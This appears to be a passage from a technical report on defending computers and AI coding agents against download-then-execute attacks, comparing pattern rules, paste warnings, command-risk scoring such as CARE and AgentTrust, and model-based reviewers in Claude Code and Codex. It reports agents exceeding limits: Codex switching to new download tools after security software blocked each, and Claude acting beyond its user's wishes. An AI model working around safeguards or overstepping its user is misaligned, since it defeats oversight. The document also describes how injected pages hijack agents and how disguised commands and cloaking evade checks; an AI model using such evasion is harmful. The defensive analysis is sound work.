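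The user's role also differs. In some of the malware tasks, the user unknowingly asks the agent to run the harmful script. In VPI-Bench, the harmful instruction always comes from the attacker, although some user requests, such as replying to emails, involve similar actions. An agent could do well in one of these tests and badly in the other.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable, because the attacks and counting rules stay the same. The fall from about 18% for Opus 4.6 to 0.4% for Mythos Preview is good evidence that Anthropic's models became harder to hijack in that test. The 10 out of 10 for the fake VPN client can't be compared with the 0.4%, because the first figure counts programs that ran after an agent had reached a particular post, and the second counts single attempts at a different set of attacks.

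## Matching commands and pages against known patterns

Even well-defended models sometimes comply with malicious instructions, so defenders also put checks outside the model. Many of these checks use pattern rules, which trigger when a page, command or sequence of actions matches a fixed description of something suspicious. Defenders can apply these rules at several points in a download-then-execute attack, with different information available at each.

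| Where the check stands | What it can inspect | What it misses | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lure page | The page's text and code | Unfamiliar designs, and pages that hide from scanners | People and agents |
| Clipboard | Text that a page tries to copy | Commands that the victim copies or types by hand | Mainly people |
| Paste into a terminal | The whole command before it runs | Commands entered another way | Mainly people |
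| Command an agent proposes | The command's text and the agent's earlier actions | The target of a mouse click, and what a program does once it is running | Agents |
| Process as it starts | The program, its arguments and what launched it | Commands that the shell handles itself, and the reason for the action | People and agents |

### Lure pages

ClickFix attackers change their domains and payloads constantly, but pages made from one template keep much the same structure. ReversingLabs (2026) used this to write a rule for YARA, a tool that searches files for combinations of text. The rule has four groups of search terms:

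- instructions, such as a mention of the Windows key
- fake verification, such as "not a robot"
- parts of a PowerShell command
- browser functions that copy text to the clipboard

A file matches only if it contains at least two terms from each of the first three groups and one clipboard function. Although an ordinary login page may have a CAPTCHA and a copy button, it normally wouldn't contain PowerShell options. But an article that reprints the rule could match, because it contains all the search terms.

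In March 2026 the rule matched 283 files in the company's collection. No antivirus engine detected more than 60% of them at the time. ReversingLabs later reported 4,062 matches, including 123 confirmed lures that every engine had missed. According to Help Net Security, the engines rated 105 of those lures clean and left 18 unclassified.

These figures show that the rule finds lures that antivirus engines miss, but not how often it flags harmless pages. The 123 lures make up 3% of the matches. The others may be harmless pages or lures that at least one engine had already caught, and the figures don't separate the two. ReversingLabs says it found the lures among millions of legitimate pages without overwhelming its analysts, but gives no false-positive rate.

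The rule also covers only one family of pages. ReversingLabs warns that other attackers may use different wording, clipboard code or PowerShell options. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found ClickFix pages that differed in layout and in how they copied the command. A lure aimed at Mac users would normally contain no PowerShell. Johann Rehberger's page targeting Claude, which has a single sentence about a "support tool", would not match either, so defenders need separate rules to protect agents from pages like his.

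Some attackers now hide the lure from scanners. Microsoft (2026) followed a group that used more than 250 domains to infect Macs. At first, anyone who downloaded one of the group's pages could find the malicious command in the code. The group then added a script that runs before the lure appears and sends details of the visitor's browser, screen and graphics hardware to the attackers' server. The server shows the lure only to visitors who appear to be using a real Mac. Simple scanners get a blank page, and more capable ones that fail the test get a decoy, such as a page for a VPN extension.

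One of the script's tests detects an open developer console, which an analyst would use to study the page. It writes a specially prepared function to the console and counts how often the browser converts that function to text. The count normally stays at zero but rises if the console is open or a tool is recording its output.

A clean scan therefore doesn't prove a page is safe for the next visitor. An agent on a Linux virtual machine would presumably get the decoy, while an agent in a Mac user's own browser might get the lure. Microsoft recommends searching for the filtering script itself, because a scanner can read its code without running it. Legitimate services that block bots use similar code, so Microsoft advises combining several signs, such as hidden form fields and the group's domain names, which combine the word "file" with dictionary words.

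### The clipboard and the paste

If a lure gets past the page scanner, defenders can still block its access to the clipboard. Ryan Chapman, an instructor at the SANS Institute, told IT Brew that company-managed browsers have a setting that stops websites from using the clipboard (*The technical controls that stop a ClickFix*). The setting blocks hidden copying, but not lures that display the command and ask visitors to select and copy it themselves. It would presumably also disable ordinary copy buttons unless the company makes exceptions.

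On a Mac, a separate security program has trouble monitoring the clipboard. Wardle (2026) explains in *ClickFix* that macOS doesn't reliably notify other programs when the clipboard's contents change. A program could keep checking, but that would slow the computer and expose everything the user copies, including passwords.

Patrick Wardle therefore chose to intercept the paste. His free tool BlockBlock gained this feature in February 2026. It works as follows:

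1. BlockBlock monitors the keyboard for Command+V, the Mac shortcut for pasting.
2. It checks whether the program in front is one of five terminal applications.
3. If so, it pauses the terminal and shows the user what is on the clipboard.
4. The user allows the paste or blocks it. Blocking also empties the clipboard.

BlockBlock warns about every paste into a terminal rather than trying to recognise malicious commands, on the assumption that people who fall for ClickFix rarely use a terminal and so will seldom see a false alarm. It misses pastes made through the right-click menu. Once the user approves one paste, BlockBlock also allows later ones in the same terminal session, including malicious ones.

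Apple added its own warning in macOS 26.4, released in March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026). Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes two alerts. "Possible malware, Paste blocked" appears when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal pastes a command from a source such as a website, chatbot or email. The user can override it by choosing "Paste Anyway". "Malware Detected, Paste Blocked" appears when macOS finds known malware in the command.

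Apple's conditions for showing the "Possible malware" alert concern the user and the source of the text, although Microsoft describes the alert as a response to potentially malicious commands. The alert can therefore work against a command nobody has seen before, but developers, who use Terminal regularly, shouldn't expect to see it when they copy a command from a fake installation page. The only alert they could still get is the one for known malware, which depends on Apple recognising the command or a website it contacts.

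Windows offers less protection at this point. Text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024) points out that Windows Terminal's warning about pasting several lines helps only if users have some idea that they might be under attack. The Run dialog seems to have no such warning. Even so, attackers in a campaign that began in February 2026 told victims to open Windows Terminal instead of the Run dialog, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns ClickFix attacks targeting Windows Terminal*. SecurityWeek's *ClickFix Attack Uses Windows Terminal to Evade Detection* reports that this got around detection designed for the Run dialog method.

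Paste warnings give agents little protection. An agent with a shell tool sends its commands directly, without pasting them. An agent that operates a Mac through the screen could trigger Apple's alert, but it could click past it, as with the SmartScreen warning.

### Rules for the commands an agent proposes

The program that runs an agent's shell commands can check each one first. Suppose that an agent proposes this command, written here in simplified form:

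fetch ADDRESS | shell

The vertical bar, called a pipe, passes the output of the program on its left to the program on its right. Here the left side downloads a script and the right side runs it immediately. A pattern rule can describe this command as a download program followed by a pipe and an interpreter. The rule would match the command regardless of the address the attacker used, but it wouldn't match a command that downloads a page and searches it for a word.

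Attackers can write the same command in other ways:

x = shell

fetch ADDRESS | x

This does the same thing, but the word "shell" no longer follows the pipe, so a simple text rule doesn't match. Defenders can't write a rule for every possible spelling, so they use a normaliser, a program that rewrites commands into a standard form before the rules run. Here it would replace x with its value and recover the original command.

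Coding agents already support such rules. In Claude Code, an administrator or user can write rules that deny, require approval for or allow particular commands. Anthropic says the program applies them in that order, so a deny rule always takes precedence. The program enforces the rules, not the model, and Anthropic notes that text in a prompt or CLAUDE.md cannot change what they permit. A malicious instruction file might still persuade the agent to edit the settings that store the rules, so those need protection too.

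Developers can also add their own checks with hooks, which are scripts that run automatically before a given action. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) uses hooks in Claude Code and Cursor to screen every shell command. Its patterns come from past attacks on software packages. One blocks code that starts a process detached from the program that launched it, a technique the paper links to the 2021 ua-parser-js attack. In Cursor, the hook is set to fail closed, so a command does not run if the check itself breaks. Such rules are easy to justify to the developers they interrupt, but they cover only techniques that attackers have already used.

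Command rules don't restrict what a program does once it has permission to run, as lecture slides from UT Austin point out about Claude Code. In the 0DIN demonstration, a rule could have checked only the project's initialisation command, not the text that the setup script fetched. Rules on command text also don't help with mouse clicks, since a click reaches the checker as a pair of coordinates, as Liu and colleagues observed.

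### AgentTrust

*AgentTrust* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) describes an open-source checker that combines most of these methods. It gives each proposed action one of four verdicts. "Allow" and "warn" let the action go ahead, "block" stops it, and "review" sends it to a person or a second check.

For a shell command, it works through these steps:

1. The normaliser produces alternative versions of the command, using nine kinds of text rewriting.
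2. The analyser compares every version with 42 patterns for risky features, in four categories: files, shell commands, network traffic and credentials.
3. The policy engine applies 170 rules, each with its own risk level and verdict. One of them blocks a download piped into a shell.
4. The most severe matching verdict wins.

If a is the original command and N(a) is the set of rewritten versions, the policy engine's verdict is:

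verdict(a) = max { severity(r) : rule r matches x, x ∈ {a} ∪ N(a) }

Because the set always includes the original, a faulty rewrite may cause a false alarm but can't hide an attack that the rules would otherwise have caught. If nothing matches, AgentTrust allows the action by default, but users can change this to "review".

The normaliser never runs any part of a command to find out what it produces, since that might carry out the attack. It therefore can't decode everything. One heavily disguised deletion command got only a warning, so AgentTrust would have let it run.

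*ClawGuard* (2026) also uses a normaliser to rewrite commands, but it treats disguise as suspicious in itself and asks the user to approve any command with a medium or high level of it. This can catch a disguised command that the software cannot fully decode. But some of the features it counts, such as inserting one command's output into another, are common in ordinary scripts, so users may face many prompts for harmless work.

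AgentTrust also suggests safer alternatives when it flags a command. For a download piped into a shell, it suggests saving the script, displaying it and then running it. The paper's example does all three in one line, so the script starts before a person or the agent can read it. It would be safer to use separate commands and decide whether to run the script after reading it.

### How accurate AgentTrust is

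Yang first tested AgentTrust on 300 scenarios, and the tool's verdict matched the expected one in 95.0% of them. It flagged 2.3% of the actions it should have allowed and let through 5.4% of those it should have blocked. Based on the number of scenarios of each type, that works out to three false alarms and seven missed attacks.

A list of 50 simple patterns, which Yang wrote as a deliberately basic baseline, raised no false alarms but missed 88.4% of the dangerous actions. This shows that a short list isn't enough, but not how AgentTrust compares with other serious products.

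Yang also used the 300 scenarios to develop the rules and assigned the labels himself, so the 95.0% measures how well the rules fit cases he already knew. Adding rules soon stopped helping on this test. In a series of runs, accuracy rose from 44.3% with 22 rules to 97.7% with 86, then slipped to 97.0% with 170. The later versions in this series included four extra rules for made-up domain names.

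A second test used 630 scenarios that Yang wrote once the rules were in place. AgentTrust matched the expected verdict in 96.7% of them, but only after Yang had patched the rules to handle scenarios they had missed. He kept those scenarios in the test and says the result doesn't show how AgentTrust would do on unseen cases. The paper doesn't give the score from before the patches, which would have been more informative.

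The same paper reports 95.4% on the 630 scenarios when it compares AgentTrust with other systems. Yang doesn't explain the difference of about eight scenarios, but the comparison may have left out the four extra rules, which account for a similar gap on the first test.

Removing the normaliser did not change the results on the 300 scenarios, few of which contained disguised commands. On the 630 scenarios, it raised the share of missed attacks from 6.4% to 15.7%. About 95 of the 630 were designed to test disguised commands, so the benefit in normal use would depend on how often attackers disguise their commands.

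Yang then used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to review everything the rules had not blocked. On the 300 scenarios, missed attacks fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. The model flagged some routine commands because it lacked context about the project, such as whether a command affected a test server or a live one. That trade-off might be acceptable to an operator whose agent handles irreplaceable data, but probably not to a developer who has to deal with each interruption.

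Some attacks use commands that look ordinary. AgentTrust missed three scenarios that installed malicious packages with names resembling genuine ones, because it has no database of package names. The function-color package from the AGENTS.md attack poses a similar problem, since the command to install a package looks much the same whether or not the package is malicious. A checker needs outside information about the package to tell the difference.

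### Sequences of harmless-looking steps

Claude ran Rehberger's "support tool" by downloading the file, making it executable and starting it. Developers do all three routinely, so a checker that judges each step separately has little basis for flagging any of them. If the checker keeps a record of earlier steps, it can detect that the program about to start came from an unknown website a minute ago, and intervene before the launch.

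One component of AgentTrust checks actions against seven patterns of ordered steps. The pattern closest to Rehberger's attack is a script download, followed by an installation and a permission change. Other actions may come between the steps. When enough steps have matched in the right order, AgentTrust raises the risk level of the current action.

However, Yang's definition only requires each step to match a type of action and a text pattern, and the steps don't have to involve the same file. During a long coding session, an agent could download one script and later change the permissions of another, and the two actions might count towards the same attack. Recording the file's path at each step would avoid this. The patterns might also have missed the start of Rehberger's attack, because Claude downloaded the file by clicking a link in Firefox, which produced no command to match.

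Removing this component made no difference to AgentTrust's accuracy in either test, because Yang cleared its memory between scenarios and it never had a sequence to detect. The tests therefore provide no evidence for or against it.

*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a more flexible method for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. The system would sit between the agent and its tools and convert each request into 20 numbers describing, for example, the kind of action and whether it carries data from an earlier step. It would then infer the stage of the attack, from exploring the available tools to sending out stolen data, using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring hidden states from a series of observable events.

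The model mainly uses the probability of moving from each stage to another and the probability of seeing a particular kind of request at each stage. ChainWatch would use these to estimate the most likely stage for every request. Five rules then apply to the last ten requests. One blocks a network request that carries sensitive data the agent has just read, and another warns when the attack seems to jump ahead two or more stages.

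ChainWatch is only a design. Narayan and colleagues found no collection of recorded sessions labelled as attacks or normal work, so they couldn't estimate the probabilities or test the system. Instead, they worked through five attack scenarios on paper, using feature values they chose for illustration. None of the scenarios consists of downloading a program and launching it. The scenarios show how the system is meant to work, but they don't measure how many attacks it would catch or how often it would interrupt normal work.

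Security teams can also connect events after they happen. In July 2026, investigators at the security company Elastic combined alerts from a developer's Mac that had Claude Code installed. Many of the alerts were noise, but the investigators were able to reconstruct a sequence in which credentials left the machine and a program was set up to start automatically. This kind of analysis can limit the damage or guide a clean-up, but it can't stop the payload from running, as a pre-execution check is meant to do.

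### Processes as they start

Security software on the computer can check a program when it starts, whether a person pasted a command, an agent sent one, or someone double-clicked a file. For Macs, Microsoft recommends an alert when Terminal launches a download or decoding tool shortly after web browsing. It also recommends flagging the removal of a file's quarantine mark just before the file becomes executable.

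Whether a rule works can depend on which parent process (the program that launched another one) it checks for. In IT Brew, Ensar Seker, the security chief at SOCRadar, advises raising an alert when a browser launches Terminal or a shell. That would catch some attacks, but in the usual ClickFix attack the victim opens Terminal, so the browser isn't its parent. Connecting the browser to Terminal then requires a rule based on timing, like Microsoft's.

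Process checks can also come too late. Wardle considered them for BlockBlock and found that macOS reports new processes but not pastes. A shell runs simple commands such as "echo" without starting a process, and reads pasted text one line at a time. By the time security software receives an event, the shell may already have run part of the command.

Agents make these rules harder to interpret. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of alerts from June 2026 on Windows computers running Sophos security software. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex set off rules that had previously fired almost entirely on malicious activity. Among the rules that block an action, credential-access rules accounted for 56.2% of hits, counted per machine, and code-execution rules for 28.8%.

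In one case, Codex was trying to install Python from its official website. It first used certutil, a Windows program for managing certificates that can also download files. Attackers often use certutil to download files, and Sophos blocked the attempt. Codex tried again a second later with a different location for the file. About ten minutes later it tried certutil several more times, then switched to bitsadmin, another built-in tool that attackers favour, which Sophos also blocked.

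Nobody had told Codex to use those tools. Human attackers also switch tools when security software blocks the first one, and that persistence used to help analysts distinguish them from simple automated malware. Sophos writes that harmless agents now routinely switch tools in the same way.

The largest group of credential alerts came from a browser-control feature in GStack, a popular set of skills for coding agents. The feature used PowerShell to decrypt stored browser data, which password-stealing malware also does. Sophos considers the example it examined almost certainly harmless.

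The data doesn't show that all of the activity was benign. In one case, Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos couldn't establish why without the script's contents. The percentages also don't show how often agents trigger alerts, because Sophos doesn't report how many machines had agents or how many actions those agents took. Sophos calls the data a "first-pass, short signal dump" and says the change is not yet large.

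### Which rules to tune

Sophos argues that some rules need adjusting for known agents, while others should keep firing whoever is responsible for the activity. It has already adjusted a rule, more than five years old, that detected a way of formatting text in PowerShell. Malware authors used this formatting to disguise commands, but agents now produce something similar in normal work. Because the formatting is harmless in itself, a rule that depends on it is much less useful once harmless programs use it too. Such a rule could still help when combined with another sign, such as a download from an unknown address.

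Rules about credentials and automatic start-up are different, because the actions they detect can themselves do damage. An agent that decrypts a user's browser data could leak it even if the user approved the task, and a hijacked agent would take the same steps. Sophos wants these rules to keep firing. An organisation that relies on the GStack feature could approve that one use instead of letting every agent decrypt browser data.

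The download rules that stopped Codex are a harder case because they blocked the installation of a legitimate program. But Codex had no particular need for certutil, and an attacker who hijacked it could use the same command with a different address. An exception for anything that Codex launches would allow that download too. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the same actions now come from harmless agents, hijacked agents and agents that attackers run, so the agent's name is little evidence of whether a particular download is safe.

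A narrower exception could depend on the file, such as a Python installer with a valid signature from the official site. The operator could also give the agent an approved way to install software and include it in the security program's refusal message. Otherwise, an agent trying to finish its task may keep looking for a tool that no rule covers. After several blocked attempts in a row, the operator could pause the session and ask a person to review the task. That would have interrupted Codex during a harmless installation, but it would also stop a hijacked agent before it found a download method that worked.

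## Scoring a command's risk before it runs

A command can be mildly suspicious in several ways without matching any pattern rule that would block it. A scoring check adds up these warning signs and compares the total with a threshold. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes such a check for the shell commands that agents propose, and its appendix gives most of the values in the formula.

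CARE sits between the agent and the shell. It receives one command at a time, along with enough information about the computer to identify the files the command refers to. It doesn't receive the user's request, the conversation or the agent's reasoning.

### How CARE calculates the score

CARE first rewrites the command into a standard form without running any of it, much as AgentTrust does. Disguised commands can get past safety checks in real products. In versions of Claude Code before 1.0.93, an attacker could bypass the check for read-only commands by writing spaces and options in unusual ways.

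CARE then gives the command four scores, each from 0 to 1. The structure score depends on how the parts of the command fit together, and CARE sets it by the most severe feature it finds. A pipe into an interpreter scores 1.00, while a pipe between two ordinary programs scores 0.05. If CARE can't parse a command that contains high-risk words, it denies the command immediately.

The meaning score starts from the program at the front of the command:

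meaning = min(1, β + b₁ + b₂ + …)

Here β is a base score for the program's class. Programs that only read files start at 0, download programs at 0.40, shells at 0.60, and programs that wipe disks at 1.00. A program missing from CARE's dictionary of about 250 programs gets 0.35. Each b adds to the score for a risky option or target, such as giving everyone permission to change a file.

The path score depends on which files the command touches and whether it reads or writes them:

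path = max γ(access, sensitivity), over every file or folder in the command

Reading an ordinary system settings file scores 0.10, because administrators do it routinely, but writing to one scores 0.70. Reading stored cloud credentials scores 0.85, the same as writing to them, because a thief only needs to read them.

The pattern score comes from 139 rules, of which 32 describe ways of downloading and running code:

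pattern = max π(r) × conf(r), over every rule r that matches

The rule's author chose the confidence value, conf(r). The weight π(r) depends on the rule's source. It is 1.00 for rules based on MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, 0.85 for rules based on GTFOBins, a public list of ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse, and 0.60 for rules that Liu and colleagues wrote without such a source. CARE takes the maximum, so ten weak matches count no more than the strongest of them.

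The total is a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows the command if the total score is below 0.15, warns from 0.15 up to 0.35, and denies at 0.35 or above. Meaning, path and pattern can each add at most 0.30, and structure at most 0.10, so CARE never denies a command on one kind of evidence alone.

### Two commands worked through

We can compare the schematic command from the previous section, which downloads a script from an unknown host and pipes it into a shell, with a command that installs a named package.

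fetch ADDRESS | shell

install PACKAGE

| | Script piped into a shell | Named package |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.40 | 0.35 (assumed) |
| Path | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pattern | 0.90 (assumed) | 0.00 (assumed) |
| Structure | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 0.49 | 0.105 |
| Verdict | Deny | Allow |

For the first command, the sum is:

0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.49

The appendix doesn't list the confidence of individual rules or the size of the additions to the meaning score, so the example assumes that a MITRE-based rule with a confidence of 0.90 matches and that nothing is added to the meaning score. Any MITRE-based rule with a confidence above about 0.43 would also lead to a denial. If no rule matched, the total would be 0.22, which leads to a warning.

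None of the four scores depends on the host's reputation. Many well-known products have instructions for developers to pipe the official installer into a shell, and those commands would get the same 0.49.

For the second command, the appendix doesn't specify how CARE classifies package installers. The example assumes the installer is missing from the dictionary, which gives a score of 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. Treating it as a download program would give 0.12, and CARE would still allow the command. Liu and colleagues probably intended this result, because their set of safe commands includes a routine package installation.

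Like AgentTrust, CARE would probably miss a malicious package unless a rule mentioned its name.

### When CARE asks a language model

A warning doesn't go straight to a language model. CARE first checks for evidence strong enough to deny the command without a second opinion. Any one of these is sufficient:

- A rule based on MITRE or GTFOBins matches, and its weight times its confidence is at least 0.80.
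- The meaning score is at least 0.70 and the program belongs to a high-risk class, such as programs that destroy data or raise the user's privileges.
- The command writes to a protected system location, or touches a file that holds secrets.

If none applies, CARE sends the command, the total and a list of the rules that matched to Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model that Liu and colleagues ran on their own server. The model must answer "safe" or "dangerous", and is instructed to choose "dangerous" when in doubt.

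One of the paper's examples copies a folder to another machine with rsync, a standard file-transfer program. The command gets 0.40 for meaning and a pattern score of 0.75 for matching a rule, which combine to a total of 0.345. The model classifies the transfer as safe, and CARE allows it. A pattern score of 0.77 instead of 0.75 would have pushed the total past 0.35, and CARE would have denied the harmless transfer without calling the model.

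In the main test, 117 of 549 commands got a warning. CARE denied 94 of them based on the existing evidence and sent the other 23 to the model. The model released three, all harmless rsync transfers.

### Clicks and staged attacks

CARE checks only shell commands, so it would have missed the browser download in the ZombAIs attack. It would also miss an agent launching a file by double-clicking it.

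Claude did use the shell to make the file executable. Based on its published values, CARE might have stopped the attack at that step. Permission changes have a base score of 0.75, which gives a total of at least 0.225. A score of 0.225 only triggers a warning, but CARE puts permission changes in the same class as gaining administrator rights, so it would apparently turn the warning into a denial. It would then seem to block many harmless permission changes too.

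An attack can also avoid that step by downloading a script and running it in separate commands. Downloading the script to disk scores 0.12, and CARE allows it. Running the saved script with a shell scores 0.18, and CARE leaves the decision to the model, which is given the script's name but not its source. Liu and colleagues say that attacks spread over several commands are outside CARE's scope. AgentTrust's sequence patterns are meant to catch such attacks.

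### How CARE did in tests

The main test used 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. Liu and colleagues had chosen the weights and thresholds on a separate set of 1,313 commands, and kept closely related commands in the same set so that near-copies didn't end up in both. They also tested a static version of CARE that doesn't use the language model and blocks every command that gets a warning.

| | Full CARE | Static version |
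|---|---|---|
| F1 | 85.64% | 84.99% |
| Dangerous commands blocked | 75.91% | 75.91% |
| False-positive rate | 0.91% | 1.82% |
| Mean time per command | 2.32 ms | 0.34 ms |
| Realised harm in the sandbox test | 52.50% | 37.33% |

F1 combines recall, the share of dangerous commands that CARE blocks, with precision, the share of its blocks that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

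Both versions blocked 167 of the 220 dangerous commands and missed 53. The full version raised three false alarms and the static one raised six, a difference too small to rule out chance.

CARE did better than a language model that judged every command. That model was the same Qwen model with a different prompt, and it reached an F1 of 73.09%, flagged 11.25% of the safe commands and took about 46 milliseconds per command. A list of 22 simple patterns raised no false alarms but caught only 17.27% of the dangerous commands.

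The speed figures were measured on a server with four high-end graphics processors. Most commands never reached the model, and the median time was 0.24 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took about 50 milliseconds or longer. Either delay is negligible for an agent that spends seconds choosing its next action.

Only five of the dangerous commands were labelled as download-and-execute attacks. CARE blocked four of them, which is consistent with a true block rate anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

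On safe commands from a separate pool, the full version's false-positive rate rose to between 8.13% and 13.04%. Liu and colleagues deliberately made this pool difficult by including 170 commands, out of 547, that contained something that looks dangerous, such as a deletion, but had a harmless purpose. A more typical set of 300 everyday tasks led to one denial, and the agent completed 57.00% of the tasks with CARE and 57.33% without it.

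For the sandbox test, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-30B prompts with harmful aims and collected the 600 commands it wrote. They tested these in an isolated container and counted a command as realised harm if the check allowed it and it then ran successfully. With no check, 449 commands (74.83%) caused realised harm. With the static version of CARE, 224 did (37.33%), about half as many.

The full version did worse on these commands. According to the published rates, the language model released 92 commands that the static version would have blocked, and 91 of them ran successfully. Liu and colleagues think it may have approved them because the same model wrote the attacks, so a different model might have released fewer.

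Neither version achieved both the 37.33% and the 0.91% false-positive rate given in the abstract, so an operator has to choose between fewer interruptions and fewer successful attacks. The sandbox had no internet connection, so the commands couldn't fetch a payload from outside, and the harm figures are weak evidence about download-then-execute attacks.

### Why 0.49 does not mean a 49% risk

Liu and colleagues describe the score as a heuristic and "not a learned probability", so the piped script's total of 0.49 doesn't mean there is a 49% chance that the command is malicious. People chose the base scores and rule confidences, and the researchers then picked weights and thresholds that worked well on their data.

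To turn the score into a probability, somebody would have to calibrate it on many commands from real agents, with attacks as rare in the sample as they are in practice. The probability for a score near 0.49 would be the share of commands with totals near 0.49 that were malicious. They would have to measure this share across the whole range of scores.

The score is far from a smooth scale of risk, as a small change to the lower threshold shows. In the static version, reducing it from 0.15 to 0.10 raised recall from 75.91% to 96.82%, but also raised the false-positive rate from 1.82% to 23.10%. The likely reason is that a threshold of 0.10 flags every program missing from the dictionary, since these score at least 0.105, and every plain download, since these score at least 0.12. CARE's optional "strict" mode uses the 0.10 threshold.

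Language models can produce numbers that look even more like probabilities. In AgentTrust's optional model review, for example, the model is told to give a "confidence" between 0.0 and 1.0 with its verdict, as Yang shows in an appendix. A model that answers 0.9 may not be right in 90% of similar cases. Until someone checks those answers against outcomes, an operator can't use them to estimate how many alarms will be false.

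### False alarms when attacks are rare

Dangerous commands made up 40% of CARE's main test, but an agent doing ordinary work will rarely propose a malicious one. Nobody has a reliable figure for how rarely, so suppose that it is one command in 10,000. CARE's test results would then lead to the following outcome for 10,000 commands:

- true detections: 1 × 0.7591 ≈ 0.76
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.0091 ≈ 91

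The share of blocked commands that are really malicious follows from Bayes' theorem, where p is the share of malicious commands, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate:

P(malicious | blocked) = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)) ≈ 0.8%

About one block in 120 would be correct, compared with 167 of 170 (98%) in the main test. CARE would tell the two kinds of command apart equally well in both settings, and only the mix of commands would differ.

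Liu and colleagues give a similar example in which 1% of commands are dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would catch about 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 90 safe ones, so nearly half of its blocks would be correct.

If one command in 10,000 is an attack, better recall would hardly help. Even if CARE caught every attack, only about 1% of its blocks would be correct. For half of its blocks to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%. To show that a checker is this accurate, a tester would have to run it on about 40,000 safe commands without a false alarm. CARE's measured false-positive rate of 0.91% is based on three false alarms in 329 safe commands. The true rate on similar commands could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.7%, or about 30 to 265 false alarms per 10,000 safe commands.

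Other detectors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranks a random attack above a random harmless run 87.9% of the time. If 2% of runs were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% of runs were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. Harmless runs that resemble attacks set off more false alerts than other harmless runs do.

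*StepShield* (2026) tests monitors for agents that go rogue, using a set of runs in which 8.1% were rogue. A language-model judge flagged 5.6% of harmless runs, and about 60% of its alerts were correct. A monitor based on fixed patterns flagged 78% of harmless runs, and only 8.9% of its alerts were correct. In CARE's main test, by contrast, the static rules raised fewer false alarms than the model. The quality of the rules probably matters more than whether the checker uses rules or a model.

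The base rate of malicious commands also changes during a session. An agent that has just read an untrusted web page is more likely to propose a malicious command than one editing its user's files. If one command in ten were malicious after such a visit, about 90% of CARE's blocks would be correct. CARE can't adjust for this because it has no access to what the agent has read. A checker with that information could apply a lower threshold after the agent opens an untrusted page.

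### Model checks in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI give language models a larger role than CARE does, though both companies let routine actions through without a model check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. A model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same information again and reasons about it before deciding.

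The first stage had a false-positive rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, and the second stage reduced it to 0.4%. But as in CARE's sandbox test, the second stage also released some actions that should have stayed blocked. In a set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. None of these cases was chosen as an example of malware, so the 17% is not a miss rate for download-then-execute attacks.

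Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the web pages or command output that the agent reads, so a hostile page can't pass instructions directly to the checking model. The check can also connect steps that CARE would treat separately. If the agent writes a script and later runs it, the model evaluates what the script does. It presumably can't evaluate a downloaded script this way, because the script's contents never appear among the agent's actions.

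The default rules restrict running code from outside repositories but allow the agent to install packages that a project already lists as requirements. This is reasonable for a trusted project, but an attacker who creates a project also controls its list of requirements. The AI Now Institute's README attack, described earlier, worked on agents that used this type of classifier to check commands.

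Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team users in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands (89%), while human reviewers stopped 13.6% of the same commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the mode's command check with synthetic cases. After Anthropic improved the check, its miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%.

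Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test the mode with prompt injections, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. This is weak evidence that the check itself works, because the attacks had an average success rate of only 0.09% against the Claude models without it. OpenAI's equivalent made a clearer difference, with attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeding 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with a reviewing model.

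Codex sends far fewer actions to its reviewer, which judges only those that would leave the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In the paper's example from internal use at OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and the reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

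Seven denials are few enough for a person to check, unlike the 91 false alarms in the CARE example. But the OpenAI figures don't show how many of the seven denials or 713 approvals were correct. The reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code or steal data. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee, since testers found ways to mislead it.

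In both Claude Code and Codex, a denial normally goes back to the agent, which can try something else. A false alarm then leads to one extra attempt by the agent instead of interrupting a person, so a large share of mistaken blocks is easier to tolerate. To limit how often a hijacked agent can retry, Claude Code returns control to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex also stops after repeated denials.

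### Scoring a skill before installation

A check that runs before a user installs a skill can take minutes instead of milliseconds. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, use that time to examine the whole skill, including its written instructions. Their detector, published in November 2026, has three layers:

1. The static layer searches the skill's files with 58,674 rules from public collections.
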